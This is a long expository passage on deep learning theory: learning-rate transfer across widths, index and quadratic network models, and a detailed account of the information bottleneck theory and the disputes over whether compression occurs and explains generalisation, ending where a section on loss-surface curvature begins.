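Learning rates apparently transfer across widths more easily in language models. Ghosh and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with Adam and found that the best learning rate at width 128 was practically optimal at every larger width they tried, even though the loss converged only as $N^{-0.52}$.

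Noci and colleagues looked for the cause in sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss surface at the current weights. On a bowl-shaped loss with sharpness $\lambda$, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds $2/\lambda$, so models with the same sharpness should have the same limit. Noci and colleagues found that, under µP, models of different widths had nearly the same sharpness throughout training, even though the gap between their losses grew. In the NTK parameterisation, sharpness fell with width and learning rates didn't transfer. This is a correlation, and Ghosh and colleagues object that nobody has worked out how sharpness determines the best learning rate.

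They propose a different explanation. At every training step, they split the improvement in the loss among directions in each layer's weights. In the Llama-style models, the top 60 directions per layer produced most of the improvement, and their contribution was almost equal at all widths. The remaining directions accounted for the advantage of wider models but were much less sensitive to the learning rate. This resembles a deep linear network with too few hidden neurons, which learns the strongest patterns and misses the weak ones. The evidence is qualitative. In the explanation's favour, learning rates transferred less well with Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads the improvement over many directions.

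Hayou cites mixed findings on µP for language models and image generators, including those in a 2025 paper by Kosson and colleagues, *Weight Decay May Matter More Than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*.

### How a network finds the right direction

µP keeps features changing at every width, but doesn't say which features a network will learn. Index models are built to answer that. In a single-index model the target depends on one hidden direction $u$ in the inputs, $y = g(u\cdot x)$, and in a multi-index model it depends on a few. The inputs are usually independent draws from a bell curve in each of $d$ dimensions.

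Early in training the output is close to zero, so the errors are just the labels with the sign reversed. The push on a neuron's incoming weights $w$ is then proportional to the average of $y\,\phi'(w\cdot x)\,x$. For bell-curve inputs, this average is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[g'(u\cdot x)\,\phi'(w\cdot x)\bigr]\,u \;+\; (\text{a multiple of } w).$$

The gradient contains the hidden direction $u$, whatever the neuron's initial random weights. Estimating the gradient from $n$ examples instead of infinitely many introduces a random error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so a moderate multiple of $d$ examples is enough to identify $u$ accurately. After that, the network only has to fit a function of one variable.

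Suppose the target is the cube of one of 1,000 input coordinates. A rotation-invariant kernel quickly learns the linear part of the cube. The rest is even harder for the kernel than the squared coordinate on the sphere, because there are about 167 million independent cubic functions. Learning even half of this remainder takes more than 80 million examples. With 100,000 examples, a network's first gradient already points mostly towards the right coordinate. The proofs mentioned earlier, that networks need fewer examples than kernels, concern index models such as this one.

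Some targets are harder to start learning. If $g(z) = z^2$, the average slope is zero, and the push towards $u$ is proportional to the existing overlap between $w$ and $u$. In 1,000 dimensions, a random $w$ has an overlap of about 0.03. The overlap grows exponentially from there, so training begins with a plateau, much as it does when a linear network learns a weak pattern.

### An exactly solvable nonlinear network

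Networks that square their inputs come closest to combining the two kinds of nonlinearity. With the activation function $\phi(z) = z^2$ and output weights fixed at 1,

$$f(x) = \sum_i (w_i\cdot x)^2 = x^{\top}Sx, \qquad S = \sum_i w_iw_i^{\top}.$$

The output is nonlinear in $x$ and in the weights, but linear in the matrix $S$. Suppose the target has the same form with a matrix $S^*$, the inputs follow a bell curve, data are unlimited, and we subtract the average output from both network and target. Gradient descent then gives

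$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 4\bigl[(S^*-S)S + S(S^*-S)\bigr].$$

When the two matrices share their eigenvectors, each eigenvalue of $S$ obeys $ds/dt = 8s(s^*-s)$. The deep linear network follows the same equation at a different speed, so the quadratic network also learns its strongest features first. A penalty on the squared weights equals the sum of the eigenvalues of $S$, so it favours solutions with few features.

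In 2025, Erba and co-workers, Ben Arous and co-workers, and others derived exact results for quadratic networks in high dimensions. According to Simon and colleagues, these results cover the error, how training proceeds and how performance scales. Other theorists have solved simplified models of attention.

Each of these models depends on special assumptions, typically normally distributed inputs and a target with a convenient form. Deep linear networks can have any number of layers but compute only linear functions, while kernel methods compute nonlinear functions but are linear in the weights. Nobody has yet found a general solvable model that is nonlinear in both the data and the weights, and Simon and colleagues put finding one first in their list of open problems. They want it to explain what depth contributes and what components such as attention and normalisation layers do.

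## What does the information bottleneck theory claim?

The information bottleneck theory describes each layer of a network by two numbers: how much information it holds about the input and how much it holds about the correct answer. Unlike solvable models of feature learning, it does not track the weights, which would require a new calculation for each new architecture or kind of data. From experiments on small networks, its proponents concluded that training slowly removes details of the input that don't matter for the answer, and that this is why deep networks generalise.

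### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A variable's entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out its value. The suit of a playing card has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, and two questions identify it ("Is it red?" and "Is it a heart or a spade?"). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

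Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = H(X) - H(X|Y).$$

Here $H(Y|X)$ is the average entropy remaining in $Y$ once $X$ is known. Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent. If $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $Y = X^2$, the two variables have zero correlation but 0.92 bits of mutual information.

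Reversible changes to how information is encoded do not affect mutual information. For example, a photograph and its negative contain the same information about whether there is a dog in the picture. Two layers can therefore have the same mutual information with the input even if their neurons respond to quite different things.

### The bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, set out to define the relevant part of a signal. A transcript of recorded speech takes up far fewer bits than the sound and loses nothing about the words, but it is useless for recognising the speaker's voice. Relevance therefore depends on a second variable $Y$ that somebody wants to predict. Tishby and his co-authors looked for a representation $T$, computed from $X$ and possibly partly random, that minimises

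$$I(X;T) - \beta\,I(T;Y).$$

The first term penalizes information the representation keeps about $X$, and the second rewards information it keeps about $Y$. The number $\beta$ sets how many bits about $X$ we are willing to keep for each bit about $Y$. At $\beta = 0$ the best representation is the same for every input, and it becomes more detailed as $\beta$ grows.

Let $X$ be the suit of a card and $Y$ its colour, which is one bit determined by the suit:

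| What $T$ records | $I(X;T)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | Objective, $\beta = 0.5$ | Objective, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suit | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The colour | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Whether it is a heart | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Whether it is a heart or a spade | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the suit takes 2 bits and keeps 1 useful bit, while recording only the colour takes 1 bit and keeps the same useful bit. The colour is the best possible representation when $\beta$ is above 1, and recording nothing is best when $\beta$ is below 1.

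The optimal curve shows the most information about $Y$ that any representation can keep for a given amount of information about $X$. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk showed in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) that when $X$ determines $Y$, the curve rises along the diagonal until $T$ contains all the information in $Y$, then stays flat. For the cards, it rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then stays flat to (2, 1).

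If $X$ only makes $Y$ more or less likely, the returns from recording more about $X$ diminish gradually. Suppose four equally common types of sky bring rain with probabilities of 5%, 30%, 70% and 95%. Recording the exact type takes 2 bits and keeps 0.42 bits of information about rain. Recording only whether rain is more likely than not takes 1 bit and keeps 0.33. If the only other option is to record nothing, the one-bit summary is best for $\beta$ between about 3 and 12, and the full description is best above that. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) explains that where the optimal curve is smooth, its slope is $1/\beta$. Each value of $\beta$ therefore picks out one point there.

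Tishby and colleagues also derived an equation for the best representation. The probability of assigning input $x$ to the code $t$ is

$$p(t|x) = \frac{p(t)}{Z(x)}\,e^{-\beta D(x,t)},$$

where $D(x,t)$ is the divergence between the predictions about $Y$ made from $x$ and from $t$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Inputs that lead to similar predictions therefore tend to share a code. Since $D$ depends on the codes, one has to start from a guess and recalculate until the answer settles. This also requires all the joint probabilities of $X$ and $Y$, which nobody has for photographs or text.

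### Layers as points in a plane

According to the data-processing inequality, a calculation on $X$ alone can't add information about $Y$. Sharpening a blurred photograph may help a viewer, but the extra clarity can't contain anything about the scene that the blurred version had lost. Each layer of an ordinary network receives only the output of the layer before it, so for layers $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_L$

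$$I(X;Y) \ge I(T_1;Y) \ge \dots \ge I(T_L;Y), \qquad H(X) \ge I(X;T_1) \ge \dots \ge I(X;T_L).$$

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed treating each layer as a single variable $T$ and plotting it with $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical axis, in what became known as the information plane. Deeper layers can't lie further right or higher than earlier ones. Networks with different architectures can be shown on the same plot, and a layer's distance from the optimal curve shows how much unnecessary detail it keeps or how much useful information it has lost.

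They argued that a good network should bring its layers close to the curve. They also noticed that as $\beta$ falls, the optimal representation abruptly merges groups of inputs at certain values of $\beta$, and conjectured that the best positions for layers are just past these mergers. The paper had no experiments, and the path it showed for a typical network was hypothetical.

### The 2017 experiment

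Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, chose a task small enough to know every probability. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary digits, which stood for 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. The label was 0 or 1, depending on whether a function of the pattern that didn't change when the sphere was rotated exceeded a threshold. They made the labels slightly random because the theory requires a smooth optimal curve, but the input still contained about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

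The networks were fully connected, with tanh activations and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) at the output. The paper's text gives the widths as 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2, but the caption of the main plot lists 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1, including the input and output. The caption's widths give 282 connections, the number reported in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent, without explicit regularisation.

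To measure information, they divided each neuron's range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals, or bins. A layer's state was the list of bins that its neurons' activations fell into, and they counted how many of the 4,096 patterns led to each state. Because the pattern determines the state, $I(X;T)$ is the entropy of the states. It is 12 bits if every pattern produces a different state, and 1 bit if the patterns divide equally between two states. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that tanh layers almost never give two different inputs exactly the same activations, so without bins they would have measured 12 bits in every layer throughout training.

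Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network 50 times, each time with new starting weights and a new random choice of training patterns, usually 85% of the total. They calculated $I(T;Y)$ over all 4,096 patterns, so it also reflects performance on unseen patterns.

At the start, the deeper layers held little information about the label. During the fitting phase, which lasted the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), $I(T;Y)$ rose quickly. Then, in what they called the compression phase, $I(X;T)$ fell slowly for most of the 10,000 epochs. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended up close together.

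The final layers also lay close to the optimal curve. For each layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the value of $\beta$ at which the layer best satisfied the equation for an optimal representation. These values matched the slope of the curve and fell from layer to layer, so compression carried more weight in deeper layers.

When the networks were trained on only 5% of the patterns, about 205, the fitting phase looked much the same as with 85%, but the layers lost information about the label during compression. With 85%, that information mostly increased.

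### Three claims to test

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, a paper that disputes the theory, divided it into three claims. Each could be true or false independently of the others:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training has a fitting phase and then a compression phase | Networks whose layers never lose information about the input |
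| Compression causes generalisation | Networks that generalise without compressing, or compress without generalising |
| The randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression | The same compression when training uses all the data at every step |

The theory claims that training has two phases: fitting, in which $I(T;Y)$ rises, and compression, in which $I(X;T)$ falls. Fitting is expected because reducing the usual classification loss raises a lower bound on $I(T;Y)$, but compression is surprising because nothing in the loss penalises $I(X;T)$. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also found compression with a different labelling rule that had no rotational symmetry. For handwritten digits, they measured the gradients instead of the information. The gradients became noisy partway through training, as in the small networks, and they argued that this was enough for compression to occur. That inference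 assumes their claim that gradient noise causes compression.

**Compression and generalisation.** The argument is a variant of the classical counting bound. Suppose a layer sorts the inputs into $K$ groups, and the rest of the network gives each group one of two labels. There are $2^K$ ways to do so, and the gap that the bound allows between training and test error grows roughly as $\sqrt{K/n}$. For typical inputs $K$ is about $2^{I(X;T)}$. Removing one bit therefore halves the number of groups, which helps about as much as doubling the number of training examples $n$. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, gives a bound of this type for inputs with very many dimensions:

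$$(\text{generalisation gap})^2 \le \frac{2^{I(X;T)} + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}.$$

If the input compression bound applied to a layer trained on 3,000 examples, with $\delta = 0.05$, it would limit the gap between training error and expected error on new data to 0.83 when the layer keeps 12 bits of information about its input, and to 0.11 when it keeps 6 bits.

Tishby and Zaslavsky used an earlier bound, which also worsens with the number of groups, to conclude that compression is "necessary for generalization". The bound doesn't prove this, because a loose upper limit on the error doesn't show that the error is large. The counting also assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone saw the data, whereas training uses the data to choose them. Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges that this could lead to considerable overfitting, but says that the noise in stochastic gradient descent prevents it.

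Each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared the average gradient in each layer with its variation between batches. For about the first 350 epochs, the average was larger, and the weights drifted steadily towards lower error. After that, the variation was much larger, and the weights moved almost at random among settings with low training error. The layers began to compress at about the same time.

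They argued that such a random walk, or diffusion, spreads the weights as widely as the low training error allows. This should maximise $H(X|T)$, the uncertainty about the input that remains once a layer's state is known. Because $I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X|T)$ and $H(X)$ is fixed, the layer's information about the input must then fall. Suppose only some photographs of dogs have houses in the background. Different batches push the weights that respond to houses in different directions, while the weights that matter for recognising dogs stay in place.

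Shwartz-Ziv later made this more precise by treating the accumulated random changes in the weights as noise on a communication line. Under simplifying assumptions, the information passing from one layer to the next along one direction is at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2\Bigl(1+\frac{A}{\lambda}\Bigr),$$

where $A$ is the strength of the signal and $\lambda$ that of the noise. If the noise grows from a fifteenth of the signal's strength to equal strength, the limit falls from 2 bits to 0.5. The argument needs the noise to grow mainly in directions that are irrelevant to the label. In experiments with different batch sizes, a later switch to noisy gradients went with a later start to compression, which fits the claim but doesn't prove that one causes the other.

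### A proposed benefit of depth

Diffusion slows down over time, so the time needed to compress by $\Delta I$ grows roughly as $e^{\Delta I}$. If several layers share the compression, each starts from an input that the previous layer has already compressed. In suitable units, compressing by 6 in one layer would take about 403 steps, whereas three layers compressing by 2 each would take about 22 in total. On this view, extra layers mainly save training time.

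Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on networks with one to six hidden layers, trained on 80% of the patterns. With one hidden layer, the network still captured information about the label poorly after 10,000 epochs. With six, the output layer captured all the relevant information within 400 epochs. These results support the claim that depth helps, but not necessarily their explanation of why. If the gradients became noisy at around epoch 350, as in their main experiment, slow compression had little time to contribute before epoch 400.

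If training ends in a random walk, as the diffusion argument holds, a huge number of different weight settings should work equally well. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that interpreting single weights or neurons can therefore be meaningless.

### Why the theory attracted attention

Tishby summarized the theory by saying that "the most important part of learning is actually forgetting". A video of a talk he gave in Berlin spread widely among AI researchers in August 2017. Quanta Magazine reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had emailed him to say that the idea might answer a major puzzle.

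The theory was well timed, because Zhang and colleagues had recently shown that neither classical bounds nor explicit regularisation explained why deep networks generalise, and it offered a mechanism that seemed to operate in ordinary training without anybody building it in. In the abstract of his lecture *Information Theory of Deep Learning*, Tishby (2018) said he would show that stochastic gradient descent reaches the best possible trade-off between accuracy and the number of examples needed. He added that the design principles for a network's layers depend only on the distribution of the data and the sample size. He had already told Quanta Magazine about unpublished runs in which networks with 330,000 connections, trained on handwritten digits, went through the same two phases.

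Engineers could also use the bottleneck objective directly, by adding a penalty on an estimate of $I(X;T)$ to the loss. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a classifier of handwritten digits trained this way, which made fewer errors than networks with standard regularisation and was harder to fool with images altered to mislead it. This is evidence that deliberate compression can help, but ordinary training has no such penalty.

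## Do networks compress information, and does that explain why they generalise?

Saxe and colleagues, in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argued that the compression Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured in 2017 came mostly from the choice of activation function and how they measured it. They also disputed the claims that noise in stochastic gradient descent causes compression and that compression is why networks generalise.

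### Tanh networks compress, ReLU networks mostly don't

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the two phases using Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which is more common in practice. Because ReLU activations have no upper limit, the researchers split the range of activations that occurred during training, from smallest to largest, into 100 bins. Information about the input rose in every ReLU layer and never fell.

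The same contrast appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, with an estimator that assumes a little noise around each activation instead of sorting activations into bins. Softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, gave modest compression, while softplus, a smoothed ReLU, gave none.

A single neuron is enough to show why. Let the input follow a bell curve with variance 1, multiply it by a weight $w$, apply the activation function and note which bin the result falls into. The information is again the entropy of the bins, and with 30 bins between −1 and 1 it can't exceed $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits. If the ReLU bins have the same width, the information in bits is:

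| Weight $w$ | Tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, the tanh outputs cluster near zero and occupy few bins. At $w = 1$ they spread almost evenly over all 30. With a large weight, nearly all of them fall in the two end bins, so the binned output carries little more than 1 bit of information, the sign of the input. ReLU maps half the inputs to zero, but the rest spread over more bins as the weight grows.

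Weights usually start small and grow during training. In a tanh network they must grow, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero and a network with tiny weights can compute only nearly linear functions. The measured information therefore rises and then falls.

### What the bins measure

The saturated neuron hasn't lost any information, because its outputs of 0.9999 and 0.99999 come from different inputs and the next layer can in principle tell them apart. If the input is continuous, the true information is typically infinite, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. In the 2017 experiment, the true information would have stayed at 12 bits.

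The compression in the plots therefore depends on where the experimenter puts the bins. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly before the tanh function instead of after it, which made them much finer near −1 and 1, compression vanished from most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest, last layers lost information, near the end of training.

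Assuming noise instead of bins also gives a finite answer, but with either method, reversible changes of encoding can now change the measured information. For example, in the two-weight network $f(x) = w_2w_1x$, we can add noise of variance 1 to the hidden neuron for measurement only. With $w_1 = 1$, the neuron holds 0.5 bits about an input of variance 1. With $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2$ a tenth as large, the network computes the same function and generalises identically, but the neuron holds 3.3 bits.

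Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied to their critics on OpenReview, a site for public peer review. They wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network with both phases, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount in *Information Bottleneck*. The critics tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. Noshad and co-workers then did find it in 2019, using their own estimator.

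Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on a review by Geiger, list six studies that observed compression, six that didn't and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv himself wrote one of the six negative studies, with Alemi, on infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks. The dispute can't end while the quantity each side measures is partly an artefact of its own estimator.

### Networks in which information really disappears

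One way around this problem is to make the noise part of the network. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron, both during and after training. The next layer then really cannot separate activations that lie too close together. The noise had little effect on the accuracy of a network for handwritten digits, which made about 50 errors without noise and 50 or 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1.

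In such a network, the information reflects how many groups of inputs remain distinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with one tanh neuron and four inputs, of which −3, −1 and 1 share a label and 3 has the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four outputs coincide and the neuron holds no information. As the weight grows, the outputs separate, and the information reaches 2 bits when all four are distinguishable. Then the three outputs with the same label approach the lower limit of tanh. The information falls to 1.5 bits when two of them merge and to 0.81 bits when all three do. With stronger noise, those three are never distinguishable, so the information only rises. Whether compression appears therefore depends on the strength of the noise, even when the noise is real.

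In a noisy version of the 2017 network, each layer's information varied with how tightly its activations clustered. ReLU networks showed almost no compression. But saturation is not the only cause of compression, because a network without any activation function did compress, as did a small example with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero.

The binned measure followed the same ups and downs as the true information of the noisy networks. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had tracked something real after all, namely the gathering of examples of the same class into clusters. (In its extreme form, neural collapse, each class shrinks to a single point.)

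Mutual information is a poor way to detect these clusters in wide layers. In the digit network, even with only two bins per neuron, nearly all 10,000 images remained distinguishable in every layer throughout training, so the binned information did not change. Yet the distances between activations showed clear clustering by class in the later layers. Estimating the information of a noisy layer properly is also hard, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

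Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values each, so the layers really were discrete and the information could be calculated exactly. On the 2017 task, averaged over 50 runs, the output layer compressed information with both tanh and ReLU. The last hidden layer also did so with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU.

They also trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits, with layers that narrowed from 16 neurons to 8, 4 and 2. It showed small phases of compression in the exact sense but reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without such narrow layers scored above 95%, even though hardly any of their layers lost measurable information.

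### Training noise is not the cause

If the random choice of batches causes compression, then compression should disappear when every step uses all the training data. Saxe and colleagues ran this test, and the tanh networks compressed just as strongly. ReLU networks did not compress under either procedure. The shift from steady to noisy gradients, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had linked to the start of compression, also occurred in ReLU and linear networks that never compressed.

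The diffusion argument also has a gap. A random walk might spread the weights as widely as the training error allows, but that spread is across many training runs. Compression concerns how well the activations of one network, with one set of weights, identify the input. Wide uncertainty about which weights a run will end with doesn't imply that any particular network discards information about its inputs.

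### Compression and generalisation come apart

To test the link between compression and generalisation, Saxe and colleagues trained linear student networks to imitate a linear teacher. The test error can be calculated exactly for these networks, as can the information if a fixed amount of noise is assumed. Information about the input grew both in a student that generalised well and in one that had as many training examples as input dimensions and overfitted badly. Conversely, tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns from the 2017 task compressed but still overfitted.

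Goldfeld and colleagues also found that compression and generalisation did not always go together in their noisy networks. Keeping the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that they barely stretched or shrank their inputs, removed almost all the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with this constraint and 97% without it. In the unconstrained network, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 while the later layers were still compressing.

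Saxe and colleagues also tested whether a network discards irrelevant detail, as it seems a good one should. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that didn't. Its information about the 70 rose at first, then fell while it was learning from the other 30, but its total information about the input never went through a compression phase. A network can therefore discard noise without compression appearing in the information plane.

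The bound that links fewer bits to a smaller generalisation gap can fail when the layer is learned from the training data. For example, a layer could output the memorised label for each training input and a fixed random label, chosen by coin toss, for every other input. Its output contains at most 1 bit of information about the input, but the network does no better than guessing on new examples. Hafez-Kolahi and co-workers published a counterexample to the conjectured bound in 2020.

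Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the bound by adding a term for this kind of memorising. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, it is

$$\text{generalisation gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{I(X;T|Y) + I(\varphi;S)}{n}}.$$

The first term is the information a layer keeps about the input beyond its information about the label. In the playing-card example, this is 1 bit if the layer records the suit and zero if it records only the colour. In the second term, $\varphi$ is the part of the network up to that layer and $S$ is the training set, so $I(\varphi;S)$ measures how much the learned weights reveal about the training examples. The memorising layer has a small first term and a very large second one. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling this sum is one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

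*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) disputes the repair, arguing that the bound depends on entropies rather than mutual information and that the claimed growth rate doesn't follow from the theorem.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also trained 540 image networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the gap between training and test loss with estimates of both terms, adding noise to make the measurement. Using the layer with the lowest value, they found that the gap had a correlation of 0.72 with the input information alone and 0.85 with the sum of both terms. When they instead ranked the networks and averaged the input information over layers, it predicted the gap nearly as well alone as in the sum (0.85 against 0.86).

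These correlations are fairly strong, but the networks differed in architecture, weight penalty and batch size, any of which could affect compression and generalisation separately. The second term, like the compressed length in the bounds that Wilson favours, measures how much the weights store, and nobody has derived from the bottleneck principle why gradient descent should keep it small.

### Changing what has to be compressed

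Some defenders have reinterpreted the objective instead. Cao, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory*, rewrite it as

$$I(X;T) - \beta I(T;Y) = (1-\beta)\,I(X;T) + \beta\,\bigl[H(T|Y) - H(T|X)\bigr].$$

For $\beta$ above 1, the coefficient of $I(X;T)$ is negative. Cao and colleagues conclude that the theory then favours more information about the input, so networks without a compression phase are not evidence against it.

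The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because the bracket also grows when a layer records useless detail, and the two terms can't be judged separately. In the card example, recording only the colour beats recording the full suit even though $\beta = 2$ is above 1. And if the theory allows information about the input to rise or fall, plots of that information can't test the theory.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a new quantity based on synergy, which is information that inputs provide only in combination. Take two random bits and an output that is 1 exactly when they differ. Either bit alone reveals nothing about the output, but together they determine it. For $N$ inputs, Westphal and colleagues replace $I(X;T)$ with

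$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[I(X_{-i};Q)+I(X_i;Q)\bigr],$$

where $X_i$ is a single input, $X_{-i}$ is all the others, and $Q$ is the network's output, reweighted to emphasise outputs that go with the correct label. For the two bits above this comes to zero. For an output that simply copies one of them it is 0.5.

On the 2017 task, the new quantity rose and then fell with all five activation functions tested, including ReLU, whereas the old one fell only with tanh. The paper also reports compression in residual networks on CIFAR-10 and in BERT, a language model, though in the smaller residual networks the quantity fell steadily instead of rising first.

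But this compression differs from that in the original theory. The formula contains no hidden layer, so it can't show that representations lose information. A fall in its value means that the output depends less on inputs taken one at a time, or on all of them but one.

The measurement problem also remains, because the main results again use bins. For CIFAR-10, Westphal and colleagues reduced each image to 50 numbers and sorted 5,000 images using 30 bins per number. With so many possible combinations, almost every image probably has one to itself, whatever the network has learned. When they repeated the work with two other estimators, one confirmed the result for the small networks. The other often showed compression in the old quantity as well, and a later rise in the new one. Neither gave interpretable results for the residual networks, and only one did for BERT.

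### Two phases in language models

In the most ambitious revival, *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied models far larger than any in the original dispute. They analysed checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo2, a family of open language models with 1, 7 and 32 billion weights. In the 7-billion-weight model, information about the input and about the text to come grew early in training. Information about the input then shrank slowly for most of the remaining training, starting at about the time the loss began to level off. The largest model behaved similarly. The smallest showed the same early growth, but then wavered and drifted away from what Conklin and colleagues regard as optimal compression.

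They suggest that models below about 7 billion weights have difficulty compressing information. But in their own comparison with Pythia, another open family of models, the 1.4-billion-weight model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-weight one was still expanding late in training. Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2, so the amount of data per weight may matter more than size.

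Sorting every neuron's activations into bins would take too much memory at this scale, so Conklin and colleagues used soft bins. They scale each activation vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction, and compare it with 100 randomly chosen directions. They then divide each vector among the 100, giving larger shares to the directions it resembles most. Averaging these shares over all tokens gives one distribution, and averaging them over the occurrences of a particular token gives another, usually with lower entropy. They take the typical difference in entropy as the information the vectors carry about the token.

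This measures how far a token determines the rough direction of the activations, ignoring their lengths and any fine differences that later layers may use. A fall therefore means that different tokens overlap more at this coarse resolution, which is close to what Goldfeld and colleagues called clustering. The overall pattern held with 50 directions and with other collections of text. These checks make a fluke less likely, but the measure still doesn't show how much information the network itself has lost.

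The labels are a simplification too. The real input is all the preceding text, but long passages hardly ever occur twice, so researchers can't average over their occurrences. Conklin and colleagues instead used the current token, or the last two, three or four, and an equally short stretch of the following text. With single tokens, information about the input fell while information about the following text held steady, as the theory predicts. With three or four tokens, both fell. The researchers think this is because preceding and following text are so alike at that length that a model can't compress one without the other. That may be right, but in the 2017 experiment a loss of information about the answer was a sign of too little training data.

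Conklin and colleagues could calculate the optimal curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so they replaced it with the diagonal on which a representation holds equal information about input and output. They used the ratio of these two quantities to score how optimal the compression is. A model close to the diagonal is also close to the true curve if the diagonal is a strict limit, but the data-processing inequality guarantees that limit only when the label contains everything the representation was computed from. A representation of the current token also draws on earlier words, which can help predict the next ones but are missing from a short label. With such a label, a ratio near 1 is an interesting regularity but does not prove that the compression is optimal.

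Across 47 open models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks, but it did not predict scores on one benchmark that tests whether models follow precise instructions. Information about the current token had a correlation of −0.38 with the average score, and information about the following text had almost no correlation. How well the activations distinguished answers that people preferred from answers they rejected was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. This measures what a model represents rather than how much it compresses.

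None of this shows that compression improves a model. The 47 models come from six families with different data and training methods, and better data or training methods could raise both the ratio and the scores. Nobody has yet tested whether making one of these models compress more, with everything else held fixed, raises its scores. Language models are also often trained on each text only once, which leaves a much smaller gap between performance on old and new examples for compression to explain.

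### What is left of the three claims

Two phases occur in some networks, but they are not a general law of deep learning. They are well established for small tanh networks and for output layers, and something similar appears in some large language models under a coarser measure. In most of these cases the change is probably geometric, meaning that activations for inputs that call for similar outputs move closer together. This can happen even when the input could still be recovered exactly from the network.

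If the disputed bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues holds, the gap between training and test error should be small when a layer keeps little irrelevant information and its weights store little about the particular training examples. Compression alone does not guarantee generalisation, and networks can generalise without it.

The claim that the randomness in stochastic gradient descent causes compression is the least well supported, since compression appears just as readily without random batches. Saxe and colleagues thought the bottleneck principle more promising for networks with built-in noise or low-precision numbers, where engineers could reward compression directly instead of relying on it to emerge during training.

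## What does the shape of the loss surface say about training?

The training loss has a value for every setting of the weights. These values form a surface, and training follows a path down it. Unlike estimates of information, the surface doesn't depend on how an experimenter divides up the activations. Its curvature predicts much of the path, but researchers disagree about whether curvature is also related to generalisation.

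### Why high curvature makes gradient descent unstable

The loss $L = \tfrac12 a w^2$ has a single weight $w$ and curvature $a$, the rate at which its slope changes. Its gradient is $aw$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ with $(1-\eta a)w$.

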